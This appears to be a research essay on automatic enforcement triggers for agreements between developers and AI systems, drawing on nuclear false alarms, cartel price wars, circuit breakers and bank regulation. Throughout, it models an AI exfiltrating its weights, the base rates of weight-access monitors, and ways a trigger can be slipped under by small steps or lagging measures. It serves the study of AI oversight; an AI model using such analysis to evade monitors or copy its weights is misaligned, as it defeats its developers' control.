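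Automation makes some steps of an attack much faster. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave two Anthropic models a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden data. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, including the harder ones, which people with AI assistance had almost never solved in an earlier RAND study.

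METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, publishes better-known figures, but they do not measure speed. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

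A model with a 27-hour horizon can do the work in less than 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a 27-hour task would take 5.4 hours, less than the 8 hours the automatic response takes. Many copies working at once could shorten a job further if it splits into separate pieces, such as searching thousands of computers for a weak point, but they would help less where each step depends on the last.

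A time horizon is a poor forecast of how quickly an AI would benefit from a breach. It is measured at a 50% chance of success, and an AI that expects a failed attempt to expose it would want much better odds. METR (2026) warns that its tests cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability without many more tasks. It also found that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

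Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. Naam compared the length of tasks that benchmark scores predict AI can complete with 80% reliability against records of how OpenAI and Google use their own models. The predicted lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Setting up on outside computers and paying for them is probably closer to this untidy work than to a self-contained test.

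Rising horizons mainly mean that models can attempt more kinds of breach. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a similar trend for hacking. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate three months earlier. Two later models exceeded both trends.

The Zero Energy results are better evidence about speed. The median time fell by almost two-thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and another proportional fall of that size would bring it to about 5.6 hours. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a response that takes 8 hours could be fast enough for one model and too slow for the next, so a developer would have to recheck the timing with every release.

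### Can states see each other's AI projects in time?

A dispute about deterrence between states depends on the same arithmetic. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the plan for deterrence by sabotage that MIRI assessed, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre, and they think AI superpowers already face this threat from each other.

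The main activity they want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and build their successors. MIRI quotes Hendrycks's view that this "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that the hardware is hard to protect, because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily.

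Critics doubt that a state would have enough time to act, or could tell when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja report that one critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take only days to weeks. MIRI objects that a government that waits for a recursion to begin leaves itself almost no margin for error. AI also takes over research gradually, so a rival can keep advancing without any one step clearly crossing the line. Inspections would help, but under MAIM a state gets them by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because the state can't make a believable threat about the line until it can see the line.

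AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments might watch chips and data centres, which are visible, and miss better algorithms, which may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a strong model that cost much less to build than its American rivals. A government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough also has a reason to attack without waiting for better evidence.

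Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. They add that if a recursion turns out to be too late a trigger, states could use inspections to enforce earlier ones. The first argument is reasonable for a threat that people will carry out, but it doesn't work for an automatic response, because a machine needs an exact trigger.

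Automating MAIM would not settle the disagreement about timing either. Suppose a government needs 30 days to detect a recursion, 20 to confirm it, 30 to decide and 10 to carry out the sabotage, or 90 days in all. Automating confirmation and decision would cut this to 40 days, so it would help only if the recursion took between 40 and 90 days. A government with six months could deliberate and still act in time, while one with two weeks would be too late even with an automatic response. With these figures, neither Hendrycks's forecast nor Abecassis's gives much reason to automate. For Hendrycks's forecast, though, this holds only if governments would use the months they had, and the Iranian case gives some reason to doubt that.

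Recent evidence supports MIRI's point that AI takes over research by degrees. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic still employs human researchers, so this is not yet a recursion, but it is hard to say how large a speed-up should count as one.

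The evidence on visibility is more mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access that no foreign government is likely to have, yet METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. States might similarly let trusted inspectors report whether a project had exceeded a limit without revealing how it works.

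### What carries over to an agreement with an AI

A developer that makes an agreement with an AI can observe the other party much better than one state can observe another. It runs the AI on its own computers and can record what the AI does, as long as the AI cannot alter the records. It may also be able to cut off access in minutes. Detection and execution can therefore be much faster than they would be under MAIM, although automation itself does not shorten them.

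Mistaken responses usually do less harm in agreements with AIs than in agreements between governments. A developer that wrongly disconnects an AI for an hour loses an hour of the AI's work, whereas a government that wrongly bombs a data centre may start a war. Acting on an unconfirmed alarm is therefore easier to justify in an agreement with an AI, provided the remedy is mild and the developer can reverse it.

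MIRI's objection to a late red line applies fully. Suppose an AI needs 20 hours to break into the system that holds its weights and another 5 hours to copy them out, and the response takes effect 8 hours after the forbidden act starts. If the trigger is the copying, the response comes 3 hours after the copying is finished. If the trigger is the attempt to break in, the response comes 12 hours before the copying can begin.

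## How often would it fire when nothing has been breached?

A machine that acts on alarms without confirming them will also act on false ones. If breaches are rare and checks are frequent, most alarms will be false even if the sensor is accurate. Acting on false alarms interrupts useful work. It also weakens deterrence, because an AI that expects to be penalized even if it keeps the agreement has less reason to keep it.

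### Rare breaches and frequent checks

Suppose a monitor checks an AI's outgoing traffic 1,000 times a day and wrongly raises the alarm in one check out of 100,000. Over a year it makes 365,000 checks and raises 3.65 false alarms. Suppose also that the AI breaks the agreement once a century and that the monitor catches 90% of breaches, which gives 0.009 real alarms a year. If every alarm sets off the response, the share of triggers that are real is

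0.009 / (0.009 + 3.65) ≈ 0.25%

The response would fire wrongly about 406 times for each time it fired rightly. The monitor is very accurate, but breaches are so rare that it has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to detect a real breach. Any test has this problem when the base rate, the underlying frequency of what it is meant to detect, is very low.

Designers can reduce false triggers by requiring alarms from two monitors. The second might record which programs open the files that hold the AI's weights. Assume that it is as accurate as the first, and that 1% of false alarms have a cause that sets off both monitors, such as an unscheduled backup that opens the files and sends out a lot of data.

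| | One monitor | Two monitors that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| False triggers | 3.65 a year | One in about 27 years |
| Breaches caught | 90% | 81% |
| Real triggers | One in 111 years | One in 123 years |
| Share of triggers that are real | 0.25% | 18% |

The second monitor removes 99% of the false triggers. But the response now doesn't fire if either monitor misses the breach, so more breaches go unanswered.

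Nearly all the remaining false triggers come from shared causes. If the two monitors' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about the same check only once in about 27,000 years. Designers therefore gain more by making the monitors different than by making each one more accurate. If shared causes accounted for 0.1% of false alarms instead of 1%, about 69% of triggers would be real. A third monitor would add almost nothing if the same backup could fool it too.

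The share of triggers that are real depends heavily on how often an AI would break an agreement, which nobody knows. If breaches happened once a year instead of once a century, about 20% of the single monitor's triggers would be real. Successful deterrence lowers this share because it makes breaches rarer without changing the rate of false alarms, so a mechanism may be working well even if it fires only by mistake.

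### When is a doubtful alarm worth acting on?

The cost of a mistake determines how sure the developer has to be before responding. Let *p* be the probability that a breach is real once the alarm has sounded, *W* the cost of a wrong response, and *B* the loss that a right response avoids. Responding is worthwhile when the expected benefit, *pB*, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − *p*)*W*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

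*p* > *W* / (*W* + *B*)

Suppose an AI that copied its weights would cause a loss of $100 million, and disconnecting it by mistake would cost $10,000 in lost work. Disconnecting it is then worthwhile if at least about 0.01% of alarms are real. The single monitor's alarms are real 0.25% of the time, so disconnecting the AI is worthwhile even though the alarm is almost always false. If permanently disabling its chips by mistake would cost $50 million, at least a third of alarms would have to be real to justify doing so, and even with the two monitors together only 18% are. The developer could let an alarm disconnect the AI, which is reversible, and require much stronger evidence before destroying anything.

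With the figures in the table, adding a second monitor prevents about 3.6 false triggers a year but lets through an extra 0.0009 breaches a year. It is worth adding only if a missed breach is less than about 4,000 times as harmful as a false trigger. In the disconnection example a missed breach is 10,000 times as harmful, so the developer should use one monitor and accept the roughly 3.6 additional mistaken disconnections a year.

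These sums can easily overstate the case for an automatic response. *B* includes only losses that the response can still prevent. If the AI finished copying its weights before the disconnection in half of all breaches, *B* would be $50 million on average, not $100 million. *W* may also grow over time, because engineers who have dealt with several needless disconnections may start to ignore the monitor or look for ways around it.

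### Why false triggers weaken deterrence

An AI deciding whether to comply compares what happens to it in each case. Let *d* now stand for the chance that it suffers the penalty after a breach, *f* for the chance that it suffers the penalty after complying, *L* for the size of the penalty, and *g* for its gain from the breach. If it complies, it loses *fL* on average. If it breaks the agreement, it gains *g* and loses *dL*. Compliance pays only if

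(*d* − *f*) × *L* > *g*

Suppose an AI gains 10 by breaking the agreement, the penalty is 100, and a breach brings the penalty 60% of the time. If a compliant AI suffers the penalty 5% of the time, a breach raises its expected penalty by 55, so it does better by complying. If a compliant AI suffers the penalty 55% of the time, a breach raises its expected penalty by only 5, so it does better by breaking the agreement, even though the humans punish breaches just as often.

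A heavier penalty could restore deterrence, but it would also increase the expected loss for an AI that complied. With *f* at 0.55, the penalty would have to exceed 200. A compliant AI would then lose more than 110 on average and might well refuse the agreement.

The same inequality shows how much the second monitor matters. Suppose the penalty is the loss of a deposit worth 100 to the AI, which it can lose only once a year. With a single monitor and 3.65 false triggers a year arriving at random, a compliant AI has a 97.4% chance of losing the deposit. A breach raises the chance to 99.7%, which adds only about 2 to the expected loss, so a gain of 10 is enough to tempt the AI. With two monitors, a compliant AI has about a 4% chance of losing the deposit, and a breach raises that to about 82%. The extra expected loss is then 78, far more than the gain of 10.

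The single monitor is even less effective because, once a false trigger has taken the deposit, the AI has nothing left to lose and the mechanism gives it no reason to comply until the next year.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Economists have studied agreements in which the parties cannot tell cheating from bad luck. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm cheats by producing more, but also if customers happen to buy less.

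The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all raise production to the level they would choose without an agreement, then return to limited production after a fixed time. Everyone's profits are low during this price war. A firm that produces a little more than its share earns more today but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the expected loss exactly cancels the gain. No firm cheats, but changes in demand still sometimes push the price below the trigger, so every price war in the model punishes firms that have kept the agreement.

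Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so weak demand must have caused the low price. They go through with the price war anyway, because if low prices didn't trigger one, cheating would become profitable again. Once the others have raised production, no firm gains by keeping its own low.

The length of the punishment matters because innocent firms suffer it. In an earlier model by the economist James Friedman, firms that detected cheating never cooperated again. With uncertain demand, that rule would end the cartel the first time the price fell too far. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms would cooperate for 40 weeks on average before each price war, so they would spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though none had cheated. If the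 punishment were permanent, cooperation would end for good after about 40 weeks on average. The figures are close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s.

A longer price war deters cheating more strongly but costs the firms more each time, so they want it to last only as long as deterrence requires. They can also make the agreement less demanding. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, showed that with the best trigger and punishment, firms generally produce more than the amount that maximises their joint profit in a single period. This reduces the temptation to cheat, so milder punishments are enough. As demand becomes less predictable, their output stays the same or rises. By the same reasoning, people who can't monitor an AI well might ask less of it and suspend it for shorter periods.

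A developer has two advantages over the firms in the cartel. It can direct the remedy at one AI, while the firms all suffer because they cannot single out a cheater. It may also be able to establish later what happened, which the firms never can because they don't find out who produced what. If the developer can prove from its logs that a backup caused the alarm, it can return the AI's deposit without weakening deterrence, because an AI that had breached the agreement could not expect the same proof. But deterrence would weaken if the developer returned the deposit whenever it thought the AI was probably innocent. The firms avoid this problem by fighting price wars even when they know nobody cheated.

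### How often missile warnings were wrong

Real figures exist for nuclear early-warning systems, which watch constantly for a very rare event. After several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the system run by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of missile attacks. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists how many emergency telephone conferences of each kind officers held between January 1979 and June 1980.

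| Conference | Who takes part | Times held in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders join | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president joins | 0 |

There was no attack in those 18 months. An automatic response tied to possible threats would have fired wrongly about every four days, and one tied to threat assessments every four or five months.

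The numbers were high partly because the designers chose to make the satellites' sensors sensitive enough not to miss a launch and left officers to sort out the results. The sensors detected the heat of missile engines, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Two of the four threat assessments began with real objects, a falling rocket body and four missiles that a Soviet crew fired in training. The other two began with faults inside NORAD's own computers. NORAD told the senators that such faults occurred two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of them before June 1980.

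### Three alarms

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Engineers had been testing software that simulated one, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. These details come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

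Officers checked the screens against the sensors. As PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, the radars could detect missiles fired from submarines near the coast, and the satellites could detect launches almost anywhere on Earth. Neither showed an attack, so the officers cancelled the alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were also fairly calm, which made some people sceptical from the beginning, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

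Accounts differ on how sceptical NORAD was. Its officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. But according to the headline of another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way.

The next major alarm came at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Over the next quarter of an hour the SAC and Pentagon displays showed different and changing numbers of missiles.

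The cause was a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's commanders could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending out.

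Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- the sensors had detected no missiles;
- the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack;
- different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The alert still lasted 33 minutes, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents. Twenty-four minutes after the first display, an officer raised the conference to a threat assessment, although everyone apparently agreed by then that the warning was false. Two minutes later the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while looking for its cause, and SAC sent the crews to their aircraft again.

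A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less. Robert Gates, later US defence secretary, recalled that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, knew the president would have only three to seven minutes to decide whether to order retaliation. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone President Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

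The third alarm was Soviet. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) attributes the reports to sunlight reflected straight into the satellite's sensors by high clouds over a missile base in Montana. The satellite's low viewing angle normally kept out reflected sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up.

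Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the radar operators had registered nothing, although radar would have detected missiles later, giving Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning instead of the 30 expected from satellites. In an interview quoted in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he adds that the alert seemed suspiciously strong because it had passed 28 or 29 security levels. He reported a malfunction and found out 23 minutes later that he had been right. Even if he had reported an attack, several higher levels of command would have examined the alarm, and Soviet plans relied on retaliating after nuclear explosions had occurred.

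### What the alarms mean for a machine

In each case the error had a single cause that could look like several pieces of evidence. In November 1979 three headquarters saw the same attack because the same simulation fed all their screens. The five launches reported to Petrov were probably sunlight reflecting off different clouds, all because of the sun's position. A program that counted screens or launches would have rated an attack more likely with each one. The faulty chip was easier to recognise because its errors were random. If it had sent the same plausible number to every command post, the officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubting it.

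A program could have made the most useful check, which was to compare the warning with independent sensors. After June 1980, SAC's duty officers were told to make this check, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. The Soviet Union began using another satellite that watched the missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not trigger a false alarm from both at once. Petrov's judgement about how wars begin would have been much harder to program beforehand, and it could have been wrong, because an enemy might have fired a few missiles first to disable the Soviet command.

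Human checking was less reliable than it may appear. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had correctly evaluated the false data and that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but they also asked whether officers busy tracing an error would have recognised a real attack that followed it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* notes that procedures designed for a surprise attack kept the alert going long after the sensors had shown nothing. A machine following the same procedures would also have kept the alert going.

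The repairs prevented particular errors but did not end false alarms. NORAD spent $16 million to move software testing to a separate site, after earlier failing to get money for separate test computers. It also stopped testing its lines with messages in the format of an attack warning. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) judged that the test-data and chip failures were preventable, but warned that unusual launches could still cause errors because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Four years later, GAO found that false events were still occurring.

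The Soviet Union's Perimeter system for nuclear retaliation had much stricter conditions. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. If these indicated a nuclear explosion, it checked whether it could still contact the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. A faulty chip or a reflection could hardly have produced all of these signs. But Perimeter could wait for explosions because its purpose was to retaliate after an attack. If a developer waited until a copy of its AI appeared on someone else's computers, its evidence would be equally good but would come too late to use.

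### China's circuit breaker

In the nuclear cases, the response did not affect whether the Soviet Union or the United States had launched missiles. In a stock market, people who expect an automatic response can cause the event that triggers it. This may have happened in China in January 2016, when the country introduced a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a large price movement.

Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. Falling prices set off both halts on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. On both days the index fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker on the night of 7 January.

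The trigger worked as written, since prices had fallen, but they may have fallen faster because the limit was near. Investors who think trading may soon stop have a reason to sell immediately, even at a poor price, while they still can. When many investors do this, the price reaches the limit. Economists call this a magnet effect. The opposite, in which prices steady as they approach a limit, is a cooling-off effect.

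The speed of the second fall on both days fits a magnet effect. The two halts were only two percentage points apart, and the first gave traders 15 minutes to realise how close the second was. *Herding boosts too-connected-to-fail risk in stock market of China* (2017), a study of how falls in some shares spread to others, says the circuit breaker restricted trading and intensified panic. This is weaker support than a direct test of the rule would be, because the paper mentions it only while discussing lessons for regulators.

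Many exchanges also limit how far the price of a single share can move in a day. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on the effect of these limits. Studies of 439 shares in Taiwan and of the Korean market found a magnet effect, while a study of futures on US Treasury bonds found that prices tended to reverse. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a calming effect in China. But a limit on single shares might calm investors where a halt to the whole market would frighten them, because investors who cannot sell one share can still sell others.

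Investors also had other reasons to sell. Figures for Chinese manufacturing were weak, the currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was expected to expire on 8 January. Share prices kept falling later that month, after the circuit breaker had been removed. The circuit breaker is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole decline. It may well have hastened the last two percentage points of the fall on each day, but two episodes in the same troubled week are not enough to prove that.

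An agreement with an AI could have the same weakness even if nobody tries to provoke an alarm. Suppose the AI loses network access for a week if its total outgoing traffic reaches a published limit. Customers who see the total approaching the limit may hurry to download their work, which could push the total over. The AI would then lose access although it had done nothing wrong. Slowing all downloads gradually as the total rose would give customers less reason to rush and leave more time to find the source of the traffic.

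## How can a trigger be avoided or misused?

The false triggers described so far were accidents. A party that understands a trigger can also break the agreement without setting it off, or set it off when nobody has broken the agreement. Designers can guard against both, but the safeguards usually cause more false triggers or slow the response.

### Steps too small to count

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term at least as far back as the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed he had beaten his rivals by inciting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

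A government can break a truce gradually. Its first violations are too small to justify a war, and it can call them accidents if anyone objects. If nobody does, it has a precedent for slightly larger ones. Schelling illustrated the tactic with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, then starts to wade, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

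China's military bases in the Spratly Islands are a recent case. According to Inkstick's *Beneath the State, Part II*, Maass often cites them because another state would have to react more aggressively to undo what China has built. Iran also exceeded its uranium limit by only a tiny amount at first.

The tactic of advancing in small steps can fail. Schelling believed that the Soviet Union had tried it in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience was limited. In October 1962 President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles. American leaders could look at the whole build-up and decide that it had gone too far, which a trigger that tests each step separately cannot do.

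A cumulative limit helps catch breaches that are each too small to set off a response. Suppose a truce ignores any advance of less than 100 metres a week. An army that moves forward 50 metres a week gains 2.6 kilometres in a year without setting off the response. A trigger that fires when the army is 500 metres past the original line would go off after ten weeks. But honest mistakes also add up, so the parties have to correct them or reset the count from time to time, and each reset lets the army advance another 500 metres before the trigger fires.

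Schelling suggested an occasional "booby trap", an unpredictable, harsh reaction to a minor violation, so that no small step would be safe. This suits mild remedies better than severe ones, since a few drunken soldiers wandering across a border should not start a war.

MIRI worries that AI will take over research gradually, which would be an example of salami tactics. MIRI prefers an earlier red line, at chips and data centres, but this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

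### A measure that moves too late

A party can also avoid setting off a trigger because the trigger measures something that changes only after the damage is done. American bank regulators have had this problem since 1991. Critics had blamed them for acting too slowly in an earlier wave of bank failures, so Congress required them to take "prompt corrective action". Regulators sort banks into five categories by capital, which is roughly a bank's assets minus its debts. As a bank's capital falls, they must take increasingly severe steps, up to closing it.

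The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test. In *Bank Regulation* (GAO, 2011), Congress's auditor, by then called the Government Accountability Office, tracked the 569 banks that fell into the lowest three categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Position at the end of September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed, with a loss to the deposit insurance fund | 270 |
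| Still short of capital or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or closed at little or no cost to the fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

Only about 5% had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without first reaching the threshold. The fund typically lost 27.7% of a bank's assets when the bank failed after corrective action, compared with 29.1% when it failed without any. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that corrective action had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

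Capital is a late indicator because borrowers often stop paying before the bank records a loss. By the time capital had fallen below the threshold, many banks were beyond help, and nearly half of those that failed did so within two quarters. GAO does not suggest that these banks were gaming the rule, but a bank that wanted to take excessive risks could do so for a long time before a fall in capital revealed it.

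The figures somewhat understate the procedure's value. Regulators told GAO that Congress had not designed it for such a sudden slump. They also thought it encouraged banks to hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, a benefit that a count of failures does not measure. Discretion did not work much better. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action or waited until the final days before failure.

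The same weakness reappeared in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap*, but other measures looked much worse. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's by 134%, while the median among 19 similar banks was 33%. Both also relied heavily on uninsured deposits, which customers are more likely to withdraw in a crisis.

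In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on measures other than capital. GAO later found that the regulators had considered such triggers but not adopted them. In 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring them, and by February 2026 Congress had not acted.

Using several measures makes a trigger harder to avoid but also more likely to misfire. Suppose regulators use three measures, each of which wrongly flags 2% of sound banks a year. If any one measure is enough to set off the response, and their errors are independent, regulators will act against about 6% of sound banks a year. For example, a measure based on fast growth may flag a bank that is doing well. One compromise is to impose mild restrictions when an early measure flags a bank, and to close only banks that have lost their capital.

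### Who may declare the breach, and until when

A violator who cannot hide a breach may still dispute who has the right to declare it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission to consider, among other things, compliance with their arms agreements. Neither side could outvote the other, so they could discuss a complaint for years without settling it. Roberts quotes an American defence secretary who called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

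Bringing in more countries to certify a breach may make the judgment more impartial, though countries with no stake in the case may not bother to act. The UN Security Council is the final judge of compliance with the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but governments care most about violations that threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

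The parties can avoid much of this by naming one certifier in the agreement, and a substitute in case it leaves or refuses to act. The parties to the Iran agreement could also have specified whether a state that left it kept the right to invoke snapback, the issue on which the United States lost in 2020. But when an agreement names a single certifier, everyone knows whom to bribe or threaten, and the parties have to trust it before they know what their disputes will be about.

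An expiry date gives the violator another reason to argue, because it may only have to prolong the dispute until the clause expires. Snapback, for example, offered no protection against a breach in the last month before it expired. An agreement could pause the countdown to expiry whenever someone files a complaint, but a party could then prolong the restrictions by filing one weak complaint after another. The other side would therefore probably insist on a maximum extension, which would restore some of the incentive to stall.

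### Alarms that wear out the owner

An adversary can repeatedly trigger a burdensome response until the defender stops responding. Many accounts of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours describe something like this.

In the spring of 1973 Egypt and Syria appeared to be preparing an attack. Israel called up some of its reserves at considerable expense, although its Military Intelligence thought war very unlikely, and no attack came. In late September the two armies began to gather again. Military Intelligence gave the same assessment, and senior commanders were less inclined to question it because it had been right in the spring.

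Israel's plans assumed about 48 hours' warning of an attack. On 5 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, according to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS. But the government did not agree to a large call-up of reserves until the next morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked early that afternoon.

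Historians have challenged both parts of this story. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of government and general staff meetings to argue that in May Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent. By this account, the army called up reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. But the government took the longer-term danger seriously and directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer.

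Kipnis (2023) argues in *The October 1973 War* that the leadership was not surprised in October either. In Kipnis's view, a political decision that Israel's leaders had imposed on the army long before kept the country from striking first or mobilising. Minutes from the hours before the war, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *If we call up reservists, the world will say we attacked*, suggest that the fear of looking like the aggressor may also have mattered. According to INSS, on the morning the war began, Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan rejected a pre-emptive air strike because of the diplomatic risk.

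The 2013 article disputes an older, more flattering interpretation, in which Egypt and Syria did intend to attack in the spring and the mobilisation deterred them. A response that prevents a breach can look just like a false alarm afterwards, so its owner may wrongly conclude that it was unnecessary.

The events of 1973 are therefore weak evidence that costly alarms make the owner of a response less willing to use it, but clearer evidence that an attacker can make its preparations look routine. Egypt announced its annual exercise well in advance, moved units to the Suez Canal to train, and then withdrew them but left some soldiers hidden near the water.

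Repeated false alarms don't make a machine less likely to respond, but the people harmed by its mistakes may switch it off or raise its threshold. They are less likely to do this if each mistaken response does little harm. Suppose that mobilising for a false alarm leaves a country 10 units worse off, and mobilising before a real attack leaves it 490 units better off. The country should respond as long as more than 2% of alarms are real, so an enemy would have to stage more than 49 false alarms for each real attack before the country would do better to ignore them. If a smaller first step does only 1 unit of harm and is just as useful before a real attack, the enemy would have to stage more than 490.

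In practice a smaller step may save much less. Elazar's high alert on 5 October was such a step, and it was not enough. INSS concludes that he and Dayan had underestimated the risk that the regular army would struggle to contain an attack before the reserves arrived.

### Setting off the response for one's own ends

Sometimes a person wants to trigger the response when there has been no breach. A 1998 American copyright statute lets outsiders do this. A company that hosts a website can protect itself from liability by promptly removing material when it receives a notice of infringement, and nobody has to check the complaint first. In 2003 Diebold, a maker of voting machines, sent such notices over leaked emails in which its staff discussed faults in the machines. A federal court found in 2004 that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights over at least some of the emails, and the company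 paid $125,000.

The statute makes people liable for knowingly sending false notices. It also lets the person who posted the material object and have it restored. But the risk of being sued may discourage honest complaints, and the right to quick restoration also helps people who really have infringed.

An insider with the authority to shut down a valuable system may be able to misuse the trigger without firing it, by demanding money or concessions in return for leaving the system alone. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single AI agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. A disgruntled operator could do a great deal of harm with that power.

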